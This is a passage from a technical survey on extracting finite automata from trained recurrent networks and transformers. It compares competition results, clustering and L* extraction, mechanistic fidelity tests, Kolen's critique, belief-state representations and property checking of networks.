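| 1.1 | 0.998 | about 0.5 | 7,708 | 0.075 | 38,400 | 0.084 |
| 1.2 | 0.998 | about 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | about 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.999 | about 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | about 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
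| 1.6 | 0.997 | about 0.5 | 18 | 0.00002 | 2 | 0.00001 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | about 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.730 | 0.327 | not given | 0.327 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 1.9 | 0.639 | 0.073 | about 200 | 0.007 | 33,700 | 0.031 |
| 1.10 | 0.647 | 0.068 | about 1,500 | 0.015 | 18,300 | 0.052 |
| 1.11 | 0.598 | 0.290 | about 500 | 0.008 | 16,000 | 0.022 |

The winners' state counts for the last three tasks are estimates from the number of learning rounds, since their algorithm adds about one state per round. The organizers do not list the error rates of models that always give the same answer, but some can be inferred from the results. On tasks 1.9 and 1.11, for example, the error rates of two submissions sum to exactly 1, as they would if one model always accepted and the other always rejected.

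Both teams solved tasks 1.2 to 1.7, six of the eleven. The networks in those tasks had learned their languages almost perfectly, so the benchmark's own DFA for each language would have scored nearly as well without any extraction.

The state counts are more informative than the errors here. Tasks 1.2 and 1.4 use the same language, and the winners' automata had zero errors on both, but the automaton for one network has eight states and the other has five. On task 1.6, a two-state DFA made one mistake in 100,000 test strings, and an 18-state DFA made two. The extra states reflect how the network actually classifies some strings, and stronger tests found many more counterexamples, but the test strings rarely triggered that behavior.

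### More states on task 1.1

The winners' error on task 1.1 fell from about 0.12 with 200 states to 0.075 with 7,708. Their report lists these figures as percentages, but the competition's table shows that they are fractions, so the larger automaton was wrong on 7.5% of strings. Increasing the number of states nearly 39-fold removed less than two fifths of the errors.

Muškardin and colleagues suggest that the network may behave like a context-free language, but its accuracy points to a different explanation. The network agrees with the DFA for the original language on 99.8% of test strings, and no minimal DFA in MLRegTest has more than 613 states. If the organizers used the same test strings for both figures, a much smaller automaton has an error of about 0.002.

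Query learning may have missed it because L* starts with the empty string and single symbols, while MLRegTest's training strings have 20 to 29 symbols. A network that was not trained on such short strings can classify them arbitrarily, and L* then has to add states to reproduce those classifications. If so, the 7,708 states describe real behavior of the network, but much of that behavior is on inputs that nobody would test.

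### Two networks trained on the same enzymes

The two enzyme networks each have one recurrent layer of 64 units, a GRU in task 1.8 and an LSTM in task 1.11. Errors were counted on a test set of 4,774 strings. For the GRU, the winners' model made 1,560 errors, and a model that always rejects made 1,561. For the LSTM, the winners' model made 40 errors, while the best model that gives every string the same answer made 1,384.

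The winners found no meaningful structure in the GRU. Mayr and colleagues submitted the model that always rejects, because their results got worse the longer they ran the extraction. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from what each network learned. The GRU was the better classifier, with 73.0% accuracy against the LSTM's 59.8%. The automaton from the LSTM faithfully copies a network that does little better than guessing, so it is useful for understanding that network but provides very little information about enzymes.

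On task 1.10, one of the context-free tasks, the winners' automaton agreed with the network on 98.5% of strings, but always giving the same answer already reached 93.2%. The winners' automaton removed 78% of the errors left by that constant answer, while Mayr and colleagues' much larger automaton removed 23%. The larger automaton's error was 0.182 on the validation strings and 0.052 on the test strings, so estimates of fidelity can differ greatly even between two samples from the same competition.

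### What the score rewarded

Memory and speed matter to someone who wants to replace a network with something smaller and faster, but they are bad measures of readability. A DFA with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes up 37 kilobytes. A submission that only returned a fixed answer used 120 megabytes in the organizers' setup, almost all of it overhead that varied with the software version. Thousands of extra states therefore added almost nothing to a team's measured memory use. On task 1.2, a model with one mistake in 100,000 finished ahead of two perfect ones because it used 89 megabytes instead of about 120.

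The language-model track used squared error on string probabilities, multiplied by a large constant because the values were so small. The scaling did not help on task 2.7, which uses biological sequences, where a 170-state machine and a five-state machine both had an error of 0 to seven decimal places. Mayr and colleagues report that the five-state machine's error on the validation strings was about 8 × 10^−34. The network evidently gives these sequences such tiny probabilities that always answering 0 would probably do as well.

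### Clustering comes out ahead

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about query learning. They trained 3,600 networks and extracted 18,000 DFAs by clustering (five per network) and 3,600 with L*. The networks had four kinds of recurrent unit (LSTM, GRU, a second-order design and an approximation of it that needs less computation), five sizes and ten random starting points. The languages were the seven Tomita languages and four balanced-bracket languages, with 2, 3, 6 and 8 kinds of bracket. For the Tomita languages, they also trained a second set of networks, stopping each once its validation accuracy passed 85%.

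They call a method stable if the accuracy of its DFAs varies little across the ten starting points:

| Networks | Clustering | L* |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita, fully trained | Accuracy similar to L*; mostly under 10 states | Accuracy similar to clustering; over 200 states in some cases |
| Tomita, training stopped early | Relatively stable | No valid DFA from LSTMs and GRUs for languages 3 and 7; unstable for 5 and 6 |
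| Balanced brackets | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points; under 50 states | 16 to 22 points for GRUs and the cheaper second-order design; on the order of 100 states |

Clustering and L* were equally accurate on fully trained networks, but clustering was clearly more accurate on partially trained ones. On the bracket languages, some DFAs that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did worse than random guessing. Second-order networks gave the most consistent automata, with both methods varying by only 0.5 to 3 points on the bracket languages.

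However, these scores measure accuracy on the task. If a network classifies 88% of strings correctly, a perfect copy of it also scores 88%, while an automaton that recovers the original language scores 100% despite disagreeing with the network on 12% of strings. A method therefore scores higher if it leaves out the network's mistakes.

The selection also favored clustering. For each network, Dave and colleagues used validation strings with correct labels to choose the best of five clustered DFAs, while L* had one attempt and no such labels. Stability doesn't imply fidelity either, since a method that returned the same DFA for every network would be perfectly stable.

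### Reconciling the two results

Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things as correct. On tasks 1.9 to 1.11, the networks were only 60% to 65% accurate, and the winners' automata agreed with them on at least 98.5% of strings. Scored on the task instead, these automata would be only 58% to 67% accurate and would look like failures.

The competition was an unfair test of clustering. Its baseline ran k-means on the hidden states, and the organizers left out every network that this baseline imitated perfectly. The organizers also included networks that read the string in both directions, where the current hidden state and the next symbol do not determine the next hidden state. The teams could submit up to 20 models a day, and Mayr and colleagues ran some extractions for 15 to 21 hours.

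The baseline's printed pseudocode also contains a mistake. It feeds each symbol to the network from the center of a cluster and, if the network then accepts, labels the starting cluster as accepting instead of the one the network reaches. For the one-unit network, the partition is perfect, but reading 1 leads to acceptance from both regions, so both are labeled accepting and the DFA accepts every string. On several tasks, the baseline's errors look like the result of giving every string the same answer, though the mistake may not be the only cause. On task 1.8, the baseline apparently rejected every string.

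The automaton's size also depends on how well the network has learned the language. Query learning produced tiny automata from networks that had learned a regular language almost perfectly, and large ones from Dave and colleagues' partially trained networks, where each mistake can add states. As Task 1.1 shows, even a network with 99.8% accuracy can still yield a large automaton if it behaves oddly on strings outside the test set.

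A fair comparison would run both methods on the same networks and score them against the networks' classifications. Weiss's experiment on 180 networks did this, but it did not include networks deliberately stopped early in training, where the two methods should differ most.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons are narrower. Slimi and colleagues report state counts, false acceptances and false rejections separately, which is good practice. On the original Tomita languages, their automata have one to four states and no errors of either kind. For language 6, the network is 99.89% accurate, but a three-state automaton agrees with it perfectly. If that automaton is correct for the language, it must disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, so the two figures must have been measured on different strings.

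*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns automata from records of the steps that AI agents took, without querying a network. It measures "fitness", or how well an automaton can replay test traces. On one dataset, the paper's own method and three older algorithms that merge states gave these results:

| Method | States | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 9 | 1.000 |
| Alergia | 12 | 1.000 |
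| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |
| RPNI | 971 | 0.984 |

The one-state automaton has perfect fitness because it allows any step at any time. Fitness falls when an automaton rejects a real trace but not when it accepts an impossible one, so the state count is the only sign in the table that this automaton is too permissive. A large automaton can also fit badly. On another dataset, RPNI produced one with 62,495 states and a fitness of 0.743.

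## Testing whether the network works the way the automaton does

An automaton can agree with a network on every test string even though the network computes its answers differently. So far, fidelity has meant this agreement on answers, or behavioural fidelity. Mechanistic fidelity also requires the network to pass through internal states that correspond to the automaton's, and those states must cause its answers. Behavioural fidelity is enough to predict answers on inputs like the tested ones, but mechanistic fidelity is needed to explain an answer or to predict what the network will do after someone changes part of it.

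### A map that commutes

Mechanistic fidelity requires a map from hidden states to automaton states that commutes with reading a symbol. Applying the map after the network reads the symbol must give the same state as applying the map first and then letting the automaton read the symbol. In the one-unit network, the map sends values of h below 0.5 to A and all others to B. If h is 0.40625 and the network reads a 1, h becomes 0.703125, which the map sends to B. The map sends the original value, 0.40625, to A, and the DFA also moves from A to B when it reads a 1.

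*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a page of an online survey, gives the full conditions. They match Blair and Pollack's conditions for an exact partition, except that some of the hidden space need not belong to any state.

A commuting map is weaker evidence than it seems that the network works the way the automaton does, because one always exists if a recurrent network agrees with its minimal DFA on all strings. The map sends each hidden state that occurs to the DFA state that the same string reaches. It is well defined because, if two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network accepts the same continuations of both, so they also lead to the same state in the minimal DFA.

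Suppose the one-unit network kept its update rule, but its output formula counted the 1s among the binary digits of h and accepted if the count was odd. The two-state parity DFA would describe its answers exactly, and the map from h to "odd" or "even" would commute. But the hidden state would only store the string, and the output formula would do all the counting. A convincing map therefore has to be simple, for example by dividing the hidden states into a few regions with straight boundaries, and it has to work on strings that weren't used to find it. Researchers also have to find a new map for each network, because *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* notes that different recurrent architectures can arrange their hidden states very differently on the same task.

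### Changing the state and watching the answers

An intervention changes a network's internal state partway through a string. If the automaton describes the mechanism, it should predict how later answers change.

In a recurrent network, changing only the part of the hidden state that the map uses is more informative than replacing the whole state with one from another string. The hidden state is the network's entire memory, so if we replace all of it, the network continues as if it had read the other string, and we learn nothing new.

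After the string 10110, the one-unit network has h = 0.01101 in binary. Changing the first digit after the point gives 0.11101, which the map sends to B instead of A. If the network works the way the DFA does, this change should switch the verdict from reject to accept, but should no longer matter once the network reads another symbol. Changing the second digit leaves the state at A, so it should have no effect. The network behaves as predicted in both cases.

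In a transformer, even replacing a whole vector can be informative, because later layers can still attend to the vectors for earlier symbols. If the model computes its answer from those earlier vectors, the replacement has little effect.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) gives two arguments that the extracted machine may depend more on how the researcher divides the state space than on the network.

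Some networks amplify small differences. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units and no input from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points were on both sides of the threshold that determines the output, and after 50 they had spread over the whole range the network visits. However small the regions are, states from the same region eventually separate, so the extracted machine appears to move at random. Kolen thought that distinguishing a small random machine from a large deterministic one was probably intractable in such cases.

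The other reason concerns where the observer draws the boundaries. Kolen imagined a point moving around a circle at constant speed while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. The runs from all possible speeds form a context-free language. If the observer adds a third region between the other two, the motion stays the same, but the record now has three runs of nearly equal length and the language becomes context-sensitive, a higher complexity class.

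*Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993) connected this to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam had argued that any open physical system can be interpreted as any finite automaton. John Searle had argued that, on such a view, the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar. Kolen and Pollack added that the observer's choices affect the complexity class as well as the number of states.

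The one-unit network does not amplify differences, since reading the same symbol halves the distance between any two values of h. But the choice of boundaries still matters:

| Cuts in the range of h | States | What the state records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | The last symbol |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 4 | The last two symbols |
| Every eighth | 8 | The last three symbols |
| 0.75 only | 2 | Whether the last two symbols were both 1 |

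Missing symbols at the start of a string count as 0s. In the first three rows, every state has one next state per symbol, so all three machines describe the same dynamics without error. In the last row, reading 1 from the lower region leads to the upper region about a third of the time on long random strings, so this cut makes the network look random.

### What the output settles

The best reply to Kolen is that a trained classifier's own output limits which cuts are legitimate. If we label the states of the four-state and eight-state machines with the network's accept or reject outputs and minimise the machines, both reduce to the same two-state DFA. The cut at 0.75 is illegitimate because it puts 0.25 and 0.5 in the same region, although the network rejects one and accepts the other.

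One reply uses Kolen's own definition, which counts two states as the same exactly when they give the same outputs for all future inputs. By that standard, the one-unit network has two states. His three-unit network has infinitely many, because nearby starting points eventually give different outputs. No finite automaton therefore describes the three-unit network, but it doesn't follow that any automaton will do. The circling point has no output of its own, so nothing restricts the observer. At any fixed speed it produces at most three different pairs of runs, so the context-free language comes from pooling many speeds. Kolen and Pollack anticipated this and described a single system whose speed drifts chaotically.

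The reply is even stronger for networks that tolerate small errors. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network performing a DFA's computation robustly must have separate regions for the DFA's states, each with a nonempty interior. The one-unit network isn't robust in this sense, because the string 1 leaves h at exactly 0.5, where any downward error turns acceptance into rejection.

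A small change makes it robust. If the update is h/3 + 2x/3, then h is at most 1/3 after a 0 and at least 2/3 after a 1. Errors smaller than 1/9 at each step never add up to more than 1/6, so they cannot push h across 0.5. But errors of only 0.05 can make the values after 00 and after 10 overlap. No cut can then reliably recover the last two symbols, so of the machines that remember one, two or three symbols, only the one-symbol machine remains. Maass and Orponen's *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* proves more generally that even arbitrarily small noise reduces analog models of computation to the power of finite automata.

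The reply leaves two difficulties. First, the number of states depends on which output is chosen. The larger machines are correct about what h stores, and they would matter if another part of a system used h for a different purpose. Second, if the output is a probability that varies smoothly with the hidden state, almost every difference between hidden states affects it. Kolen's definition then gives infinitely many states, as it did for the two-state weighted automaton, and any finite list is an approximation of the kind Smolensky described.

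Kolen made an exception for engineering. He wrote that the network's dynamics may not matter if the goal is to obtain a finite-state machine and throw the network away.

### Decoding automaton states from 500 networks

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, looked for a map from the hidden states of recurrent networks to the states of minimal DFAs. They used about 500 random regular languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a network on 1,000 strings, half of them accepted, and ran it alongside the DFA. They then trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the DFA's state from the network's hidden state.

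Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, including small neural networks. But decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs grew. Michalenko and colleagues therefore merged DFA states into "superstates", each time choosing the pair whose merger improved decoding most. Any merger makes decoding easier, and a decoder with only one state to choose from is always right, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Their mergers improved accuracy more, and a few were usually enough for a decoder to reach 90% accuracy.

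They also tested whether decoding commutes with reading a symbol. They decoded the current hidden state, ran the DFA on the next symbol, and checked whether the resulting state was in the superstate decoded from the network's next hidden state. Merging only a few DFA states was enough for high scores on this test too.

The mergers often made sense to a person. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge each read a run of letters from a to d, in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, the method tended to merge states that occur at the same position in the string.

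However, any two states of a minimal DFA differ on whether some continuation is accepted. Merging them loses that distinction, and the merged automaton may accept strings outside the language. If the network really treats the two states as one, it must make mistakes.

Such mistakes may have gone unnoticed because every rejected string in the training data was a rearrangement of an accepted one. Suppose an address consists of letters, an @ sign, more letters, a dot and an ending in different letters. A network that did not track whether an @ sign had appeared would accept addresses with no @ sign or with two. Every rearrangement of a valid address has exactly one, so neither the training data nor a test set built the same way would reveal these mistakes. The email network that Weiss and colleagues studied, which was a different network trained on different data, did accept 25.net.

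Michalenko and colleagues showed that a coarse version of the DFA is easy to read from the hidden states. They did not intervene on those states, so their results don't show that the networks use it. A list of superstates is shorter than the exact automaton and may be closer to what the network learned. Checking whether it is closer would require testing the network on the strings that only the merged automaton accepts.

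### Three languages, six architectures

In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) compared automata with the hidden states of simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs, two kinds of feedforward network, and transformers. The three languages were strings with an odd number of 1s (XOR), strings with at least one 1 (OR), and strings with no 0s (AND). Training used all strings of up to 12 symbols, and the trained networks made no errors on 100 test strings of 19 to 24 symbols.

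For each recurrent network, Llarena plotted the path of the hidden state on an example string. The path often visited more points than the DFA has states, but every point was in the region with the correct verdict. Llarena concluded that the DFA's states correspond to regions rather than single points.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the minimal DFA for each of the three languages has one accepting and one rejecting state. Whether a prefix is accepted therefore determines its state, and any network that classifies every prefix correctly must be in the correct region. A harder test would use a language such as the set of strings without two consecutive 1s, where the DFA needs different states for two prefixes that are both accepted. Llarena mentions this limitation and leaves a test based on all continuations for later work.

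The feedforward networks and transformers add up contributions from all the symbols at once. Llarena broke these sums into running totals and found that, for OR, the totals reflected the number of 1s so far. Only the recurrent networks learned XOR, so the XOR results for the other architectures come from networks with hand-built weights. In the trained transformers, the DFA appeared at the output only after Llarena rescaled two internal quantities by factors found by trial and error.

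A count maps easily to a DFA state. For OR, zero maps to the rejecting state and every other count to the accepting state, and this map commutes with reading a symbol. But an intervention could still distinguish counting from the DFA. Subtracting one from the running total should make the network reject if the total is one, but not if it is two. The DFA cannot predict this difference because it puts both totals in the same state.

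Llarena calls explanations by automata inherently causal, because they break a model's behaviour into steps. But the study did not test whether the networks' answers depend on these states as the automaton predicts, which it could have done by replacing one state with another and checking the later answers. For the feedforward networks and transformers, a counter seems a better explanation than a list of two states.

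### Transformers that represent beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, called a belief. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent these beliefs.

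Their main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. Each symbol has a 3 × 3 matrix of probabilities, which updates the belief in the same way as the rescaled state vector of a weighted automaton. The matrices in the paper give:

| Symbols read | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| AA | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
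| AB | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Longer strings keep producing new beliefs. When these beliefs are plotted as points in a triangle, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the same fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have produced the fractal by itself.

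A second process repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. A transformer that represented only that prediction could represent those beliefs identically. But the distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched those between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Recovering the beliefs required combining all the layers.

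A finite list of states works well for the second process, where a deterministic automaton with 36 states describes the best predictor exactly. It suits Mess3 less well. Because the transformer reads at most ten symbols, a finite list exists, but it could need a state for each of 88,572 strings. Mess3's three hidden states and three matrices describe the same beliefs in 27 numbers, so the faithful description is a small symbolic machine whose current state is a continuous vector.

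Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the transformer updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the matrices do. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 and found a different procedure. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one version, a symbol's weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back. The sums form a different fractal, which the next part of the layer turns into the correct one. The resulting beliefs match those of the small machine, but the transformer does not compute each belief from the one before.

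Interventions suggest that transformers use these beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced the part of a transformer's activations that represents a belief with the corresponding part from another sequence. The transformer then predicted that other sequence's next symbol almost as well as the unaltered transformer predicts the next symbol of its input. This is good evidence that the belief affects the next prediction, but mechanistic fidelity would also require the right effects on later predictions.

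According to *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a proposed set of discrete states should pass two tests. The transitions between states should hold on data not used to find them, and changing the state should change predictions in the specific way the set implies. Both tests are hard to pass on Mess3 because its symbols never reveal the hidden state with certainty.

### Pretrained language models on hidden Markov models

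Large language models can predict sequences like these from examples in the prompt, without further training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports interventions on Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing the belief in the model's activations usually moved its predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, asked which procedure such models follow. They gave 12 models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, each with four hidden states and two, four or eight symbols. The predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. Dai and colleagues then compared several explanations:

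- A bigram predictor uses only the last symbol.
- A linear n-gram predictor adds up separate contributions from each of the last n symbols.
- A spectral predictor updates a vector one symbol at a time, like a weighted automaton.

All three estimate their numbers from the sequence so far. Dai and colleagues tested whether each one's internal quantities could be decoded from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. They also intervened on 1,024 pairs of sequences, replacing a whole activation vector, its main components, or only the part the decoder uses.

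Changing information that could be decoded from the network sometimes did not change its predictions as expected. In one type of process, hidden states last a long time and symbols are unreliable, so a good predictor has to combine many symbols. For this type, the bigram prediction was easy to decode, but changing it had essentially no effect on the output. The correct belief could also be decoded in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector in those layers did not change the prediction as expected. A likely reason is that later layers recompute the belief from the vectors for earlier symbols. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, the correct belief was easy to decode, but replacing the whole vector did not steer the prediction.

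Of the three candidates, the linear n-gram with n = 4 had the strongest causal effect on this type of process. When the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, all three had strong effects. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best predictor from a limited window of recent symbols instead of updating a belief step by step. This evidence calls for some caution because the n-gram quantity they changed is a set of scores for the next symbol, so the intervention comes close to writing in the desired answer. That can't fully explain the result, because changing the bigram prediction had almost no effect on the slower processes.

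If Dai and colleagues are right, a finite list of states can describe the model, but awkwardly. With four symbols and a window of four, an automaton needs 256 states to record the window, while the linear n-gram needs only 64 weights. The model also revises its estimates of these weights as it reads, so an automaton with fixed probabilities that matches its predictions late in a long sequence may match them poorly near the beginning.

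## Reading the automaton and checking properties with it

A person can list every state and transition of a DFA and use the list to determine how it treats strings of any length. In the three-state DFA for strings without two consecutive 1s, both symbols lead from the rejecting state R back to R. Once a string contains two consecutive 1s, the DFA therefore rejects it however it continues. These two transitions prove this for infinitely many strings, while running the network on samples would confirm it only for the strings sampled.

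A program can also compare two DFAs exactly. As Marzouk notes, each regular language has a unique minimal DFA. The program minimises both DFAs and follows each symbol through them in parallel from their start states. If the states match one to one, with the same labels, the two DFAs accept the same strings.

### Size, symbols and names

These advantages shrink for a human reader as the table grows. A program can quickly search the 441-state automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from their list network, but few people would read it. The size of the alphabet matters as much as the number of states. A ten-state DFA over a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 200,000 transitions. Labels such as "any digit" shorten the table only if many symbols have the same effect.

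The states also have no descriptive names. L* gives some help in naming them, because its table contains a prefix that reaches each state and suffixes that distinguish it from the others. In the three-state DFA, Q is the state after the prefix 1, and one more 1 distinguishes it from P. A reader can guess from this that Q means "the last symbol was a 1, and there has been no pair so far". An automaton with hundreds of states would require hundreds of such guesses.

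### A property check by hand

To test whether a DFA ever accepts a string with two consecutive 1s, a program combines it with a second DFA that accepts exactly the forbidden strings. This second machine is the three-state DFA with its labels swapped, so only R accepts. The program runs both machines on the same symbols and lists every pair of states they can reach together. For the DFA of the one-unit network, there are four such pairs:

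| Pair | First DFA accepts | String is forbidden | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, P (start) | no | no | A, P | B, Q |
| B, Q | yes | no | A, P | B, R |
| B, R | yes | yes | A, R | B, R |
| A, R | no | yes | A, R | B, R |

At the pair (B, R), the first DFA accepts a forbidden string, so the property fails. The shortest path to this pair gives the shortest violation, the string 11. If one DFA has n states and the other has m, the search visits at most nm pairs.

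The same check on the three-state DFA that L* learned reaches only the pairs (P, P), (Q, Q) and (R, R). The first machine accepts in P and Q, and the second only in R. No reachable pair has both machines accepting, so this DFA accepts no forbidden string of any length.

### What carries over to the network

The one-unit network ends at h = 0.75 on the string 11 and accepts it, which confirms that the network itself breaks the rule.

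A check that finds no violation is weaker evidence, because the network may still violate the property. Suppose the network from which L* learned the three-state DFA makes a single mistake and accepts 0110. The DFA still passes the check, but the network violates the property. When the DFA passes, every violation by the network is a string on which the two disagree, so if the DFA has a PAC guarantee, at most a fraction ε of random strings are violations. This bound can be uninformative when forbidden strings are rare. In the earlier example where about 1% of random strings contain aa, a network could accept all of them and still meet an error bound of 2%.

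An extracted DFA can also accept violating strings that the network rejects. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to 99.91% test accuracy on action sequences from a car's cruise controller. The requirement was that each braking action follow an acceleration, with no other braking in between. Of ten extractions at two settings, seven finished within 200 seconds, and five of those seven automata violated the requirement. But the network rejected every violating string that the check returned. The researchers then drew two million strings for each of the five automata and found no violation that the network accepted.

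All seven automata exceeded the limit on their number of states, and the average error bounds were 7% and 23% for the two settings. False alarms are to be expected from such automata, and running each string through the network identifies them immediately.

### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues avoid false alarms by running L* on a different language, the set of strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. For each membership query, a program answers "yes" only if both conditions hold. If the network never violates the property, this language is empty and an automaton with a single rejecting state describes it, however complicated the network is.

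If the learned DFA accepts any string, at least one query must have returned "yes", and the string in that query is a real violation. Other strings that the DFA accepts may not be violations, because the DFA is still an approximation.

An empty result comes with a PAC guarantee, but the check behind it amounts to ordinary random testing. The DFA gains an accepting state only after a query finds a violation, so an empty DFA means only that there were no violations among a few short strings and the random sample. For the cruise controller, the check took an average of 0.004 seconds with a sample of 669 strings and half a second with 66,847.

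The learned DFA is more useful when there are violations, because it shows what they have in common. In one test, the researchers deliberately trained a network for a shopping site on faulty sequences, in which users bought products with an empty cart or clicked "buy" twice in a row. The method found both faults in every setting. One automaton showed that a user could open a session, list the products and buy with nothing in the cart. Finding the first violation of the empty-cart rule took 0.7 to 3.9 seconds on average. Finding the first double click took 37 to 81 seconds, longer than the 8 to 36 seconds needed to extract a DFA of the whole network.

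Another network classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or anomalous. Thirteen of the 29 message types never occurred in the normal logs used for training, so the researchers checked the requirement that the classifier flag any log containing one of them. The classifier had not classified any anomalous log as normal in a test on 33,600 logs, but every run of the method found violations of this requirement. The automaton showed that the classifier could miss such a message if it was one of the first two in a log.

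The property does not have to be regular, because the method only needs a program that can check one string at a time. That program can even be a second network. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita language 5 and another on part of that language, then used L* to learn a DFA for the strings the two classified differently. Both networks had passed a check that they accept only strings in language 5, but the DFA was not empty. For example, the second network rejects the empty string, which the first accepts.

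### Checking each hypothesis

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, still learn the network's own language but check the property on every hypothesis along the way:

1. L* proposes a DFA, and a program searches it for a violation.
2. If there is one, the network classifies that string. If the network accepts it, the violation is real and the search ends. If not, the string is a counterexample that improves the DFA.
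3. If there is none, the program tests random strings for any that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Such a string also goes back to L*. If the sample contains none, the method reports that the property holds, with a statistical guarantee.

They compared this with random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it. They checked 138 properties on LSTMs trained on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states. Each property allowed every string in the original DFA's language, and usually some others, so every violation was an error by the network. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

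| Method | Average time | Properties with a violation found | Average length of violation | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check each hypothesis | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting first is the worst choice here. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 when the property guided the learning. Random testing found the most violations, so anyone who only wants to know whether a network violates a property may not need an automaton at all. But the violations it found were ten times as long, and it is hard to tell from a string of 111 symbols what went wrong.

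A hypothesis can also help find a family of related mistakes from a single one. One violation was abcee, and the string abce formed a loop in the DFA. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all the resulting strings. An automated version of this test found such faulty loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

The same method can check robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the verdict. On two simple languages, with strings of 50 to 500 symbols and up to five changes, it took an average of 15.7 seconds, compared with 24.0 for random testing. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) analyzes the network directly instead of using an automaton. It calculates ranges that must contain the network's internal values and splits the ranges that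 are too loose. This gives certified bounds that do not depend on how closely an automaton matches the network, but they hold only around particular inputs, and the approximation errors can build up with each time step.

### A formula instead of a table

A DFA describes how to recognise a language, but the reader still has to work out what the language is. Ghosh and Neider therefore explain networks with formulas of linear temporal logic, which has operators for "at some point" (F), "at every point" (G) and "at the next symbol" (X). Their tool, LEXR, uses a solver to find the smallest formula that fits all the counterexamples found so far, then tests it on random strings with a PAC bound. The user can restrict the explanation to certain kinds of strings.

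For the network that accepts strings containing an a, restricted to strings that also contain a b, the tool found the formula F a ∧ F b, which means "an a at some point and a b at some point". The tool took 13.5 seconds on average, and the formula matched the network on every test string. L* took 218 seconds for the same task and produced much larger automata.

The formulas were not always better than the DFAs. For a network trained to accept strings containing ab, restricted to strings with a c, LEXR reached its 400-second limit with a formula that agreed with the network on only 57% of strings, while the DFA, with 43.7 states on average, agreed on 99%. On a network for balanced brackets, the formulas were perfect for nine of twelve restrictions and close to chance for the other three. Temporal logic also cannot express parity, which a two-state DFA recognises.

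The most informative result came from a network trained on the rule G(a → X b), "every a is immediately followed by a b". The network scored 100% on its test set, but LEXR returned a different formula:

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

Here U means "until" and ∨ means "or". The formula requires a b after every a but allows any number of c's in between. Sampling had found an accepted string containing acb, so the network does not follow the strict rule. The formula has only seven distinct parts, but it takes some effort to read.

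### Machines from game-playing networks

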